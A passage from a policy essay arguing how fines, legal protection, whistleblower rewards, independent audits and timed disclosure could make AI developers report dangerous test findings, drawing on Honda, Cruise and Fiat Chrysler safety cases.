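Here $R$ is the cost of reporting the flaw, and $p$ is the chance that the flaw becomes public if the company doesn't report it. $L$ is what the company would then lose through bad publicity and delays, and $F$ is the fine for hiding the flaw. Suppose the publicity and delays would cost a developer $10 million whether it reports the flaw or someone else exposes it. Legal protection and confidentiality could reduce the cost of reporting to $2 million.

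| Fine for hiding the flaw | Protection for reporting it | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | 91% |
| $35 million | No | 22% |
| $1 million | Yes | 18% |
| $35 million | Yes | 4% |

In this example, a fine of $1 million, the most that the three state AI laws allow for a first violation, has little effect by itself. Protection has slightly more effect than a fine 35 times as large. The figures are invented, and many managers would report a serious danger regardless of the consequences. But the example illustrates why a regulator should not rely on fines alone, particularly when concealment is unlikely to be exposed.

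Protection needs conditions, or companies will use it to excuse flaws they don't intend to fix. It could apply only if the company reports promptly and fully, before anyone else raises the problem. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating after it learned that the government was investigating. If late cooperation earned as much leniency as an early report, companies would have little reason to come forward first. Protection also should not cover a company that keeps running a dangerous model unchanged, or prevent injured people from seeking compensation.

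Whistleblower rewards increase the chance of exposure. In December 2015 Congress created a reward programme for employees of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealers. An insider whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. On a penalty the size of Honda's, that would be $7 million to $21 million. The programme also lets insiders keep their identities confidential, and federal law prohibits employers from retaliating.

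Rewards are promising for AI because several people usually know about a serious test result. More than 100 people knew what Cruise had left out. But a direct copy of the existing reward scheme would pay nothing for a first violation of the state AI laws, because it requires fines above $1 million and the maximum fine for a first violation is no higher than that. It would also pay nothing if the law had never required the developer to report the finding. Lawmakers would need to lower the threshold or raise the fines, and clearly require developers to report.

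Audits can find omissions even when no insider comes forward. If an auditor had picked five of Honda's reportable death and injury cases at random, the auditor would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one that Honda had not reported. Even an auditor who accepted Honda's narrow reading of "notice" would have had about an 80% chance. An auditor of an AI company could likewise pick a sample of alerts and failed test runs and check whether each had led to a report or to a written reason for not filing one.

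The auditor has to be independent. Honda gave its first audit to Bowman and Brooke under its existing arrangement with the law firm. NHTSA then required two further audits by third parties and made Honda agree to publish the results without claiming legal privilege. Fiat Chrysler also had to publish an audit, and an independent monitor reviewed its compliance. An auditor can examine only the records that exist, so AI developers would also have to keep their logs for a minimum period.

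Confidentiality reduces the harm a developer risks by reporting early, especially when it has not yet confirmed the finding. But if AI reports stayed secret permanently, outsiders could not spot omissions as the Center for Auto Safety did with Honda. One compromise would be to keep a report confidential while the developer investigates, then publish it by a fixed date without details that would help people misuse the model. Removing the developer's name would offer limited protection, because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess who filed the report.

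None of these measures stops a developer from avoiding tests that might reveal dangerous tendencies, and heavier fines for hiding findings could encourage this. A regulator that wants honest reports therefore also needs to require a minimum amount of testing, so that avoiding tests is not the easiest way to comply.
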